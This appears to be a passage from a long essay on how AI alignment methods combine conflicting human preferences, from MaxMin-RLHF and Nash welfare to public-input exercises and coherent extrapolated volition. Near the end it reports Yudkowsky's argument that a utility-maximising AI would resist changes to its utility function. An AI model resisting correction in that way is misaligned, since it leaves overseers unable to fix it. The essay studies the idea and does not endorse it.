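If everyone must live with the same outcome, sampling a policy only makes it random who loses. The earlier example of dividing 100 units between two projects, with each unit worth as much as the last, shows how other designs differ.

| Rule | Groups of 51% and 49% | Groups of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise average utility | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
| The same, with at least 20 units for each group | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 |
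| Maximise the worst-off group's utility | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| Maximise Nash welfare | 51 to 49 | 90 to 10 |
| Proportional lottery | 51% chance of 100 to 0, otherwise 0 to 100 | 90% chance of 100 to 0, otherwise 0 to 100 |

Under maximin and Nash welfare, a stronger optimiser gets closer to the split in the table, but going past it would not raise the score. The trouble with these rules is what the developer has to specify before they can run.

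### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn maximin into a training method. An algorithm sorts labelers into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\Big\}.$$

One experiment used a model trained to write film reviews for a majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews without regard to length.

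*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated that experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority badly when the minority made up less than about 20 percent of the population. Its objective ignores a group's size, but the accuracy of the group's reward model depends on how many comparisons the group supplies. The error bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so the bound for a group that supplies 1 percent of the data is about ten times as large as the bound for a group that supplies the other 99 percent. SharedRep-RLHF therefore learns a set of common traits from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to weight those traits. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent over MaxMin-RLHF. It should help less with a minority that cares about something nobody else does.

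Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores, however many are collected. A developer could add 100 to every score in one group's model without changing how it ranks responses, and that group would then never count as the worst off. Someone has to decide what a score of zero means for each group before the scores can be used to identify the worst-off group.

The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose policy Y gives everyone a utility of 0.5, and policy X gives 0.8 to each of 50 people in the north of a city, 0.6 to each of 40 in the east and 0 to each of 10 in the south. If the developer groups the south with the east, that group averages 0.48 under X, so maximin chooses Y. If the developer groups the south with the north, the lowest group average under X is 0.6, so maximin chooses X, which gives people in the south a utility of 0.

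Smaller groups prevent this kind of hiding, but they make it easier for an extreme minority to force concessions from everyone else. Suppose one person in 1,000 opposes both projects and values only the units left unspent. If that person is treated as a group, they get as much as each of the other two groups, so a third of the budget goes unused.

Nash welfare is less exposed to this. With groups of 51 and 49 percent, it maximises $0.51\log x+0.49\log(100-x)$, where $x$ is the first project's share. The maximum is where $0.51/x=0.49/(100-x)$, which gives $x=51$. The opponent of both projects would get a tenth of a unit instead of a third of the budget. A two-point error in measuring the groups would move the split by two units instead of 100.

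But Nash welfare also requires a zero point from which to measure each group's benefit. Suppose 100 units are divided between groups that make up 90 and 10 percent of the population. If both groups start at zero, maximising Nash welfare gives the minority 10 units. If the developer decides that each group already has the equivalent of 12.5 units from other services, the totals that maximise Nash welfare are 112.5 and 12.5, so the minority gets none of the 100 new units.

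Average utility, Nash welfare and maximin all belong to the family of weighted *power means*, $\left(\sum_g w_g u_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$. The average has $p=1$, Nash welfare is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and maximin is the limit as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. In the 51-to-49 example, $p=0.9$ already gives a split of about 60 to 40. Shapira and colleagues describe training methods for this family and a way to build a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of many values of $p$. A school board could then compare a few timetables instead of having to choose a value of $p$.

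### Chances in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a policy that gives each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it needs to know people's favourites, and pairwise data can't always reveal them. Kim and colleagues use an upper limit instead. Anyone whose favourite is $y$ votes for $y$ against every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed $y$'s worst head-to-head result:

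$$s(y)=\min_{z\neq y}p(y,z),\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{s(y)}{\sum_z s(z)}.$$

In the example population, 55 percent rank A first, then B, then C, and 45 percent rank B first, then C, then A. A's worst pairwise result is 55 percent, B's is 45 percent and C's is 0, so the policy gives A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent. Removing C would not change these probabilities, whereas a reward model fitted to all three pairs put B first only because C was on the list.

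The limit is looser when half the people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each response's worst result against another is 50 percent, so each gets a third of the probability. A and C therefore get only two thirds of the half that their supporters' numbers would justify. With $M$ responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee each group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, which is two thirds for three responses and a tenth for 20.

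In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the method's choice to a randomly drawn film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF and 77 percent for Nash learning. But the method gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share, while each of the other methods left out some group's favourite entirely. Part of the loss in preference is unavoidable, because if 51 percent of people prefer A to B, a rule can't always choose A and still give B a chance.

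The method also limits manipulation, but only loosely. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't push its favourite above $(1+w)/2$ by lying, which is 55 percent for a tenth of the population.

For film recommendations, the lottery is repeated, so the proportions even out over time. For a one-off decision, it has the same drawback as random dictatorship. Repetition doesn't help with dangerous options. If 1 percent of people want something catastrophic and the system draws a new policy for each of 100 decisions, the chance of choosing the catastrophic option at least once is 63 percent.

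### Ranking whole policies

A system that acts many times can divide benefits without a lottery by serving different people on different occasions. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore treats entire policies as the alternatives, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of frequencies form a geometric solid, and a person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume made up of policies that person likes less. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten, or adding a constant, leaves these ranks unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to compare people's scales.

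One rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank among all the people is as high as possible. There is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 36.8 percent ($1/e$) of the possible policies. The proof represents the possible policies as a convex solid and considers the policy at its centre of gravity. Each person's preferences define a flat cut through that point, with the policies they like less on one side. By a theorem of the mathematician Branko Grünbaum, any such cut leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side.

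Another rule, the *proportional veto core*, lets any x percent of people veto x percent of the policies. In the 100-unit example, the 51 percent veto every split that gives them less than 51 units, and the 49 percent veto every split that gives them less than 49, so only the 51 to 49 split survives. An extreme minority of 1 percent can veto only 1 percent of the policies, so it has less power over the outcome than it would under maximin.

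Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules in a simulation of five warehouses, where a system could inspect only one at a time. Uninspected warehouses became risky and then had accidents. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and in another, ten people each cared about a random subset. The table gives the Gini index of people's results, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

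| Rule | Five people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Maximise the lowest reward | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda, using volumes | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Maximise the lowest rank | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The comparison favours rank-based rules. The researchers drew the size of each person's penalties at random, then rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality. If the larger penalties stood for real harm, it might be right to inspect those people's warehouses more often. Borda's good result also doesn't carry over to the 100-unit example, where a person's rank rises steadily with each unit, so adding up ranks gives the majority all 100.

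Ranks based on volume also depend on a baseline, the set of possible policies. Suppose two projects share 100 units and a law guarantees the first at least 40. The first project can then get between 40 and 100 units, and the rule that equalises ranks picks the middle, a 70 to 30 split. Without the law it would have picked 50 to 50, which the law also allows. Whoever controls the list of possible policies can therefore change the result. Alamdari and colleagues also say their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions.

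### Limits on harm

A developer can also keep the utilitarian sum but forbid outcomes that leave anyone's utility below a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise $\sum_n w_nU_n$ subject to $U_n\ge b_n$ for every person $n$, where $b_n$ is that person's floor. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which person $n$'s weight is $w_n+\eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero unless the person is exactly at their floor.

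The extra weight also equals the average utility lost for each unit of the floor. In the 100-unit example with a floor of 20, the 49 percent minority needs an extra weight of 0.02 to match the majority's 0.51, so each unit of the floor lowers average utility by 0.02. A 10 percent minority needs an extra weight of 0.8, so the same floor lowers average utility by 40 times as much.

How well this protects minorities depends on where the floor is set. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors, including what a person would get from a coin toss, what they would get under random dictatorship, and a small fraction of the most they could lose. A floor at the status quo would be a poor choice for Boston because it would block any timetable that made one family's hours worse, even if it gave most children a fairer start. A more flexible version accepts someone's loss if the average gain is large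 enough. With its *public spirit* setting at 0.5, a person may lose as much as the average person gains, and at 0.9 they may lose nine times as much.

They compared these protocols on real people's choices in four domains. In the kidney data, people chose between two patients who differed in five respects, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and each person made about 400 choices. The food data came from 19 people involved with a charity, who each made 45 choices about where to send donations. The trolley problems came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The data on model responses came from 2,387 annotators in a dataset that covers five countries. They estimated each person's weights on the features and calculated how well each protocol would serve that person, compared with a coin toss.

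| Domain | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 16% |
| Model responses | 60 points | 26% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 42% |

Random dictatorship's losses were largest where people were most evenly divided. But when choices were nearly deterministic, it gave people more equal results in all four domains than either the utilitarian optimum or RLHF.

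On model responses, all three of these protocols left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Harm limits brought everyone up to the chosen floor, so the gains went to people whose preferences ran against the average. Everyone else did worse, and their losses grew as the floor rose. A few people caused most of these losses, and removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. This gives a developer a reason to leave such people out of the sample. They may also be hard to identify. Two sets of estimates of people's effects on each other, each based on half of every annotator's answers, correlated at only 0.39.

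The participants in these experiments judged who should get a kidney, and none of them was waiting for one. "Worse off" therefore means only that the system decides against a participant's views on average. The floors protect participants from this, but they don't protect patients from being passed over.

### Optimising less

The developer could instead keep the same rule and optimise it less strongly, which requires no groups, zero point or floor. Kim and colleagues tested a small language model with 1,000 simulated people who had favourites among ten colours, and varied how strongly the policy concentrated on the best-supported colours. At the softest setting, people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 62 percent of the time, and every colour got at least 9 percent of its proportional share. A sharper setting raised the win rate to 84 percent but lowered that minimum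 to 0.03 percent.

More random choices lead to less inequality partly because they benefit people less. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people's results spread further apart as choices became more deterministic under the utilitarian, RLHF and random-dictatorship protocols. If the system tosses a coin for every decision, everyone's gain is zero.

Lowering the optimisation strength also affects both mistakes and disagreements. In the earlier examples, reducing β from 5 to 1 raises a 45 percent minority's share of the answers from 27 to 45 percent, but it also brings back the wrong medical advice that stronger training had nearly removed. A developer could lower β only on contested prompts, but would first have to identify them, and ordinary comparison data often isn't enough to tell disagreement from error. A calibrated set of reward models avoids this trade-off on prompts where everyone's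 labels agree, though it too can treat careless labels as a minority view.

For shared outcomes, weak optimisation keeps the result close to where it started, so it protects whoever the starting point favours. If the split starts at 50 to 50 and can move by only ten units, the smaller group keeps at least 40. If it starts at 95 to 5, the smaller group can't get more than 15, even under a rule that would otherwise give them 49. Weak optimisation would likewise have left much of the inequality in Boston's old timetable in place.

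## Whom do public-input exercises ask, and how do they combine the answers?

A floor, a group reward model or a proportional lottery protects only the people the developer has counted. The kidney experiment counted the participants' opinions but not the patients'. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the legal term *standing* for the question of whose views are included. AI researchers have mostly studied how to measure people's values, and social choice theorists how to combine them, so standing has had less attention than measurement or aggregation.

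One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. Fast driving saves the passengers time, but it uses more energy and pollutes everyone else's air. Suppose a company adds up utilities to choose among three speeds:

| Group | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passengers | 5 each | 4 each | 0 each |
| 20 residents | 0 each | 1 each | 1.2 each |
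| 100 future people | 0 each | 0.1 each | 0.6 each |

If only passengers count, fast wins with 50, against 40 for medium and 0 for slow. If residents count too, medium wins with 60, against 50 for fast and 24 for slow. If future people also count, slow wins with 84, against 70 for medium and 50 for fast. The rule and everyone's preferences are the same in all three cases. If the company gives future people half weight, medium wins again, with 65 against 54 for slow.

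If the company lets people vote on who counts, the result depends on who votes first. If only the passengers vote at first, and they vote selfishly, they will keep the residents out, because medium speed would leave each passenger worse off by 1. If residents can vote from the start, they can outvote the passengers by 20 to 10 and bring in future people, since slow speed suits residents slightly better than medium. Baum makes the general point with the history of voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women could vote only after men had voted to let them. Somebody has to choose the starting group, so designers can't leave the question of who counts to the AI.

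Every rule for whom to include has difficult cases. Excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity, although parents may speak for their children's interests. Future people have nobody in a similar position to speak for them, and living people tend to care less about them. A designer might exclude violent or malicious people, but ideas about who is unfit have changed a great deal over time. Baum also considers including animals, ecosystems and AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals, but somebody would have to choose those representatives.

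The design of a public-input exercise also depends on why the developer is asking the public. If people deserve a say in whatever affects them, everyone affected should have standing. If the aim is to get better answers from a crowd, the developer needs a standard for "better", and Baum points out that taking this standard from the crowd would be circular.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per statement.

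Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and it found two. It scores a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, much as Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities. If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.38. A statement with 65 percent support in both groups scores 0.42. The second statement ranks higher even if the first group makes up 80 percent of participants, which would give the first statement 84 percent support overall and the second 65 percent.

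This protects a small group, as long as the software recognises it as a group. It also leaves disputes unresolved. A statement that puts the common good before individual liberty, or the reverse, is dropped because it divides the groups, so the constitution gives the model little guidance where people disagree most. Few people voted on each statement, too. If 70 percent of 34 voters agree, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so chance probably decided some of the cases near the cut-off.

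Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two documents overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well on tests of ability and helpfulness, and the public's model showed less social bias. But the public's model was a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

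### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. The survey concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, but participants didn't read it. They each saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices.

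A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with it about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That average doesn't show how disagreement was distributed across people, since it would be the same if everyone rejected a fifth of the model's rankings or if a fifth of people rejected all of them. OpenAI also warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text.

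Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The project concentrated on preferences that participants shared. The reviewers also weighed product plans, safety policy and risks that the survey couldn't show, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is sensible because participants had judged single answers without considering such effects. But no formula connects the rankings to the amendments, so outsiders can't check whether more support for a proposal would have improved its chances. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

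A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the combining step more explicit by publishing criteria that the same participants had rated from −10 to 10, such as whether an answer about universal basic income should cite real trials. Participants could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

In the full version, a response that meets a criterion earns

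$$\text{average rating} \times (\text{number of raters})^{1/4}.$$

A criterion that 16 people rate 4 on average is worth 8 points, while one that a single person writes and rates 10 is worth 10. Adding up the ratings would have given 64 and 10. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so they couldn't vote them down, which would also help anyone who wanted to exaggerate.

A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to stick to economics and another wanted it to include Islamic context. The short list contains neither request, but it includes a criterion that the answer mention gender equality, which conflicts with the first request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

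The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The researchers also ranked the responses for the whole group by averaging each response's position across people, which is the Borda rule. The scores matched this group ranking better, agreeing with about three quarters of its pairwise orderings. OpenAI presents the dataset as a tool for understanding disagreement and diagnosing how models behave.

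### Who wrote the documents now in force?

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. On contested opinions, under the wording OpenAI quoted in its 2025 survey, the model should help with requests from any point on the spectrum. This works for outputs that can differ from user to user, but it can't settle where the boundaries should be, because those are the same for everyone.

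The new version also limits what the model may infer about people's wishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", so the model isn't supposed to do its own social choice. Mowshowitz says the Spec's red lines and the order of priority among instructions are essentially unchanged.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding document for Anthropic's models, plays a central part in their training. Claude is meant to be even-handed on divisive subjects and, where feasible, to act in ways that a wide range of people could accept. This aim of broad acceptability resembles the Polis score, except that Claude has to guess what the groups are and how they would react. The author list includes several Claude models, which gives AI systems a mild form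 of the standing that Baum thinks advanced ones might deserve. The acknowledgements thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers.

The essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the constitution's answer to who decides is simply "Anthropic decides", and that such a thorough document makes open questions look settled. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker, because a vague document would leave the company with at least as much power and give critics less to argue with. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly argues for publishing detailed rules because they give more people something concrete to question.

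### When people talk before they vote

These surveys mostly recorded the opinions people already had. Arrow's theorem likewise starts from a fixed preference profile and a fixed list of alternatives, but deliberation can change both.

Condorcet's three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which creates a majority cycle. Suppose that after a discussion the third voter still likes C best but now prefers B to A. B then beats both A and C by two votes to one, which removes the cycle. Discussion can also produce an alternative that wasn't on the list. If half a group wants X and the other half wants Y, no voting rule can select a compromise that nobody has proposed.

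Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to do both with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which they described in 2024. Participants in Britain, more than 5,000 in all, discussed political questions in small groups without meeting:

1. Each person wrote an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method, a relative of ranked pairs, chose the winner from those predictions.
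4. People criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views had moved closer together by the end. That preference is modest, but the machine is much cheaper to run with thousands of groups. The convergence is harder to interpret, because people may have understood each other better, or the system may have produced wording vague enough for everyone to accept. If everyone agreed that a chatbot should "be fair", for instance, its developer would still face all the original disagreements about fairness. Whoever trains the drafting model also has some control over which compromises people see.

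### A statement for every large enough group

*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the aim of a single common statement. It produces a short list that represents the range of opinion. Suppose $n$ people will get a list of $k$ statements. The method assigns everyone to one statement on the list, with $n/k$ people for each (rounded if necessary). The list fails if, for some rating $\theta$, there is a group of people $S$ and a statement $\alpha$, on the list or not, such that

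- $S$ has at least $n/k$ members,
- everyone in $S$ rates $\alpha$ at $\theta$ or higher, and
- everyone in $S$ rates their own assigned statement below $\theta$.

The list satisfies *balanced justified representation* if no group that is large enough and agrees on a statement has all its members left with statements they like less than that one.

Suppose 12 people get three statements, so four people are enough to count as a group under the condition. Eight people rate every version of statement A at 4 and everything else at 0. The other four rate B at 4 and everything else at 0. The three most popular statements are all versions of A, but that list fails because B's four supporters are all assigned a statement they rate at 0. A list of A, B and an unpopular statement C also fails. Only four people can be assigned to A, so at least four of its eight supporters are assigned a statement they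 rate at 0. Two versions of A and one of B satisfy the condition, which gives each group statements in proportion to its size.

If B had only three supporters, they would have no guarantee. The same goes for four people who dislike A but can't agree on an alternative.

A simple procedure always finds a suitable list. From the people not yet assigned, it picks the statement and the group of $n/k$ people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, assigns the group to it, and repeats with everyone else. To see why this works when $n/k$ is a whole number, suppose that a group $S$ could still complain about missing $\alpha$. When the procedure first assigned a member of $S$, all of $S$ was still unassigned, so it could have chosen $\alpha$ with a lowest rating of at least $\theta$. The lowest rating for the choice it made must therefore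 have been at least $\theta$, so that member rates their statement at $\theta$ or higher and has no complaint.

The proof assumes that the procedure can search all possible statements and determine how everyone would rate them. In practice, language models write the statements and predict the ratings, so the guarantee depends on how well they do both. In a test about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, 93 of 100 US participants said a list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

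A list of five conflicting statements still isn't a policy. This may not matter for a chatbot's answer, since Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining several winning answers into one response that shows the range of views. But a developer has to choose a single limit on what the model will help with. The list shows which groups the developer has to answer to when making that decision, but the developer needs another rule to choose among the statements.

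### Which decisions has the public reached?

Writing principles is only one stage of building an AI system. Setting the stages that Bachmann and colleagues list beside the exercises above shows how narrow the public's part has been:

| Stage | What these exercises let the public do |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a system for some use | Nothing |
| Collecting training data | Nothing |
| Labelling | Supply judgments, but not set the rules for collecting them |
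| Choosing the model's architecture | Nothing |
| Choosing training objectives | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning and alignment | Write principles (Anthropic) or prompt amendments (OpenAI) |
| Evaluation and release | Supply criteria for scoring responses, but not decide on release |
| Behaviour in use | Nothing collective, though users can adjust their own chatbot |

Some of the gaps are easier to defend than others. Few people have views on a network's architecture, although they may care about its effects on energy use or on how well experts can explain its decisions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that expert organisations could represent the public on architecture. Direct public input is better suited to decisions about release. For example, people could set a limit in advance on the bias they would accept in a system that filters job applications, by taking the median of their answers. As with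 school start times, nobody could move the limit their way by exaggerating.

One proposed test of whether public input does any good is for a developer to generate outputs with and without it, then check which ones people prefer. Anthropic had the two models it needed for this test in 2023 and could have asked the participants to compare them. A test of actual influence is necessary because a system can meet some fairness conditions, such as treating everybody equally, by ignoring everybody.

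### How many people, and who writes the questions

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points, whether the population is a city or the world. But these samples weren't random, and each person saw only a small part of the material. OpenAI's English requirement excluded most of the world's people, and reweighting can't recover opinions that the sample doesn't contain. In *CoVal*, about 17 people judged a typical prompt. Even a random sample of that size would include nobody from a group that makes up 10 percent of the population about one time in six.

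Asking more people doesn't make a sample representative if the developer selects them in the wrong way. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. All of them had already chosen to use the product, so the survey left out people who avoid it or who lose work because of it. Knowing that people want more free time also does little to settle what Claude should do when two people want incompatible things. Conitzer and colleagues point to the methods that citizens' assemblies use to draw representative panels, or to elections in which people choose who will give feedback for them.

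A more basic limit is that the organisers control the agenda. In the 2023 exercise, participants could at least put their own statements in front of others. In 2025, OpenAI chose both the prompts and the responses, and it says it is less likely to adopt changes to the higher levels of its instruction hierarchy, which contain the rules that users can't override. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, which users can often change for themselves, and the least over the limits that apply to everyone.

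None of these exercises asked whether a company should build a more capable model, or how soon. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials settle such questions in private, and cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The companies would no longer control the agenda, but the assembly would have no obvious way to enforce its decisions. A US law requiring companies to write the assembly's conclusions into their models' governing documents could face a constitutional challenge. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues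 that the First Amendment's protection of speech is an obstacle to regulating the contents of those documents.

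## Must aggregation be settled before very capable AI is built?

An assembly that set the pace of AI development would also have to decide what must be ready before the most capable systems are built. One candidate is the aggregation rule itself. The argument for making it a prerequisite has five premises:

1. A very capable AI will make decisions that bind everyone.
2. Any such decision applies some aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it.
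3. Different rules lead to different decisions.
4. Strong optimisation makes the differences larger.
5. Once a powerful system acts on a rule, people may be unable to change it.

If all five are true, postponing the question lets whoever builds the system pick the rule by default, perhaps permanently.

### How strong are the premises?

Whether a single AI's decisions will bind everyone depends on what people build. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against one system that infers everybody's preferences and optimises the total. They think that planning on that scale is computationally intractable, and that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. They think the likelier result is "a tyranny of creator values". But decisions can affect everyone even when no single system makes them all. In *AI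 Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the example of the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' trading algorithms.

The claim that every shared decision applies some rule is hard to deny because it is so weak. Bachmann and colleagues model deployed AI systems as social choice functions, and in that sense even a system that ignores everybody has a rule, which returns the same result whatever people prefer. This doesn't mean that somebody must write the rule down in advance. For example, no formula describes how a parliament turns preferences into laws.

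Aggregation rules can pick different winners and still rank the same alternative last. In the 23-voter profile of Conitzer and colleagues, each of three rules picked a different winner. If we add an alternative D that all 23 voters rank last, all three rules rank D last, so a system that only had to avoid D could use any of them. Critch and Krueger similarly argue that it may be easier to agree on what counts as misalignment than on what counts as alignment, because people disagree about what would benefit humanity but nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad.

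The claim about optimisation is well supported. The example of dividing 100 units between two projects showed that a weak optimiser stays close to its starting point whichever rule it follows, while a strong one carries the rule out in full.

The argument is persuasive mainly because the choice of aggregation rule might be irreversible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he writes that a self-modifying system that maximises a fixed utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". A changed system would do worse by the original function, so preventing the change helps to maximise that function. But this argument applies to only one kind of design, and engineers may be able to build powerful systems that accept correction. The urgency of choosing an aggregation rule therefore depends partly on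 whether they can.

### Obedience first, politics later

Some people think the technical problem should be solved first. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that without a technical solution "it doesn't matter what the would-be designer of a superintelligence wants". A system trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and weighing people's wishes more fairly would not prevent that. He compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution, though he added that a project could still fail at that last step.

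A fuller version of this position is that developers should make AI do what its operator intends, and governments should then decide what operators may do. Critch and Krueger describe this as the optimistic view, without endorsing it. In its favour, they cite the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against ozone-damaging chemicals, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also mention the engineers who created the internet's protocols by rough consensus, with no formal hierarchy. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to alignment, which would similarly draw on compromises political institutions have already reached.

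Leaving the choice to politics has an advantage, because voters can replace a legislature and a legislature can repeal a law. But 14 years may be much too slow for a technology that changes every few months. An obedient AI also makes its operator more powerful before anyone has decided what operators may do, which is a problem if the operator doesn't want to be governed. So this position doesn't require an aggregation rule in advance, but it does require deciding who may give the AI orders and who can overrule them.

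### Many people, many machines

Critch and Krueger also doubt that a powerful system would have a single operator for long. They sort delegation into four cases, by whether one person or several delegate to one AI system or several. A sufficiently united institution can count as one person. Most safety research has dealt with one person and one system. They argue that soon after somebody solves that case, outsiders will want a share of control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reasons to sell copies, and rivals will have reasons to build their own. The result is many people delegating to many systems.

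They recommend preparing for a bad outcome, though they don't predict one, because in their view pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

Others, such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, see having many systems as part of the solution. They want AI systems to serve many different people and purposes, within limits that the affected parties negotiate. But obedient systems can still produce bad results together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes failures of control, where a system doesn't act on its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, where the systems work badly together.

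Suppose two cities share a reservoir, and each perfectly controls an AI that decides how much water to draw for it. If both AIs draw lightly, each city gets a benefit of 3. If only one draws heavily, its city gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both draw heavily, each city gets 1. Each AI serves its own city better by drawing heavily, whatever the other does, so both cities end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

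The two systems could reach a better result by bargaining, but bargaining is also a way of combining preferences. Suppose two parties divide 100 units by maximizing Nash welfare, the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. They split the units 50 to 50 if both would otherwise get nothing, but 70 to 30 if one would otherwise get 40 and the other nothing. The party that needs the agreement less gets more, and people with no capable AI of their own may not be included in the negotiation.

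Critch and Krueger give a reason to work on aggregation early that holds even if nothing is irreversible. If competing groups have no good way to share control of one system, each has an incentive to race to build its own. A system that could take in the beliefs and values of several groups would weaken that incentive.

### Letting the AI work out the rule

Yudkowsky proposed having a capable AI find out our *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not fulfil his wish for the diamond.

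The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Its first task would be to work out what should replace it, which might be a different procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. So the programmers would not have to get the rule exactly right.

One objection is that extrapolation needs its own rule for the disagreements that remain. Yudkowsky says coherence is not a majority vote, and that a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. If each person's preference is weighted by its strength, the 10 percent win whenever they care more than six times as much on average. Somebody must decide how to measure that strength, which brings back the problem of comparing utilities between people.

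Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, offers several answers. Where wishes don't cohere, as with pizza toppings, the AI should leave people alone. That doesn't work for a school timetable. If two people want different juices and only one kind is available, the AI should look for one that both like. Failing that, it should "flip a coin or something", which with two people amounts to random dictatorship.

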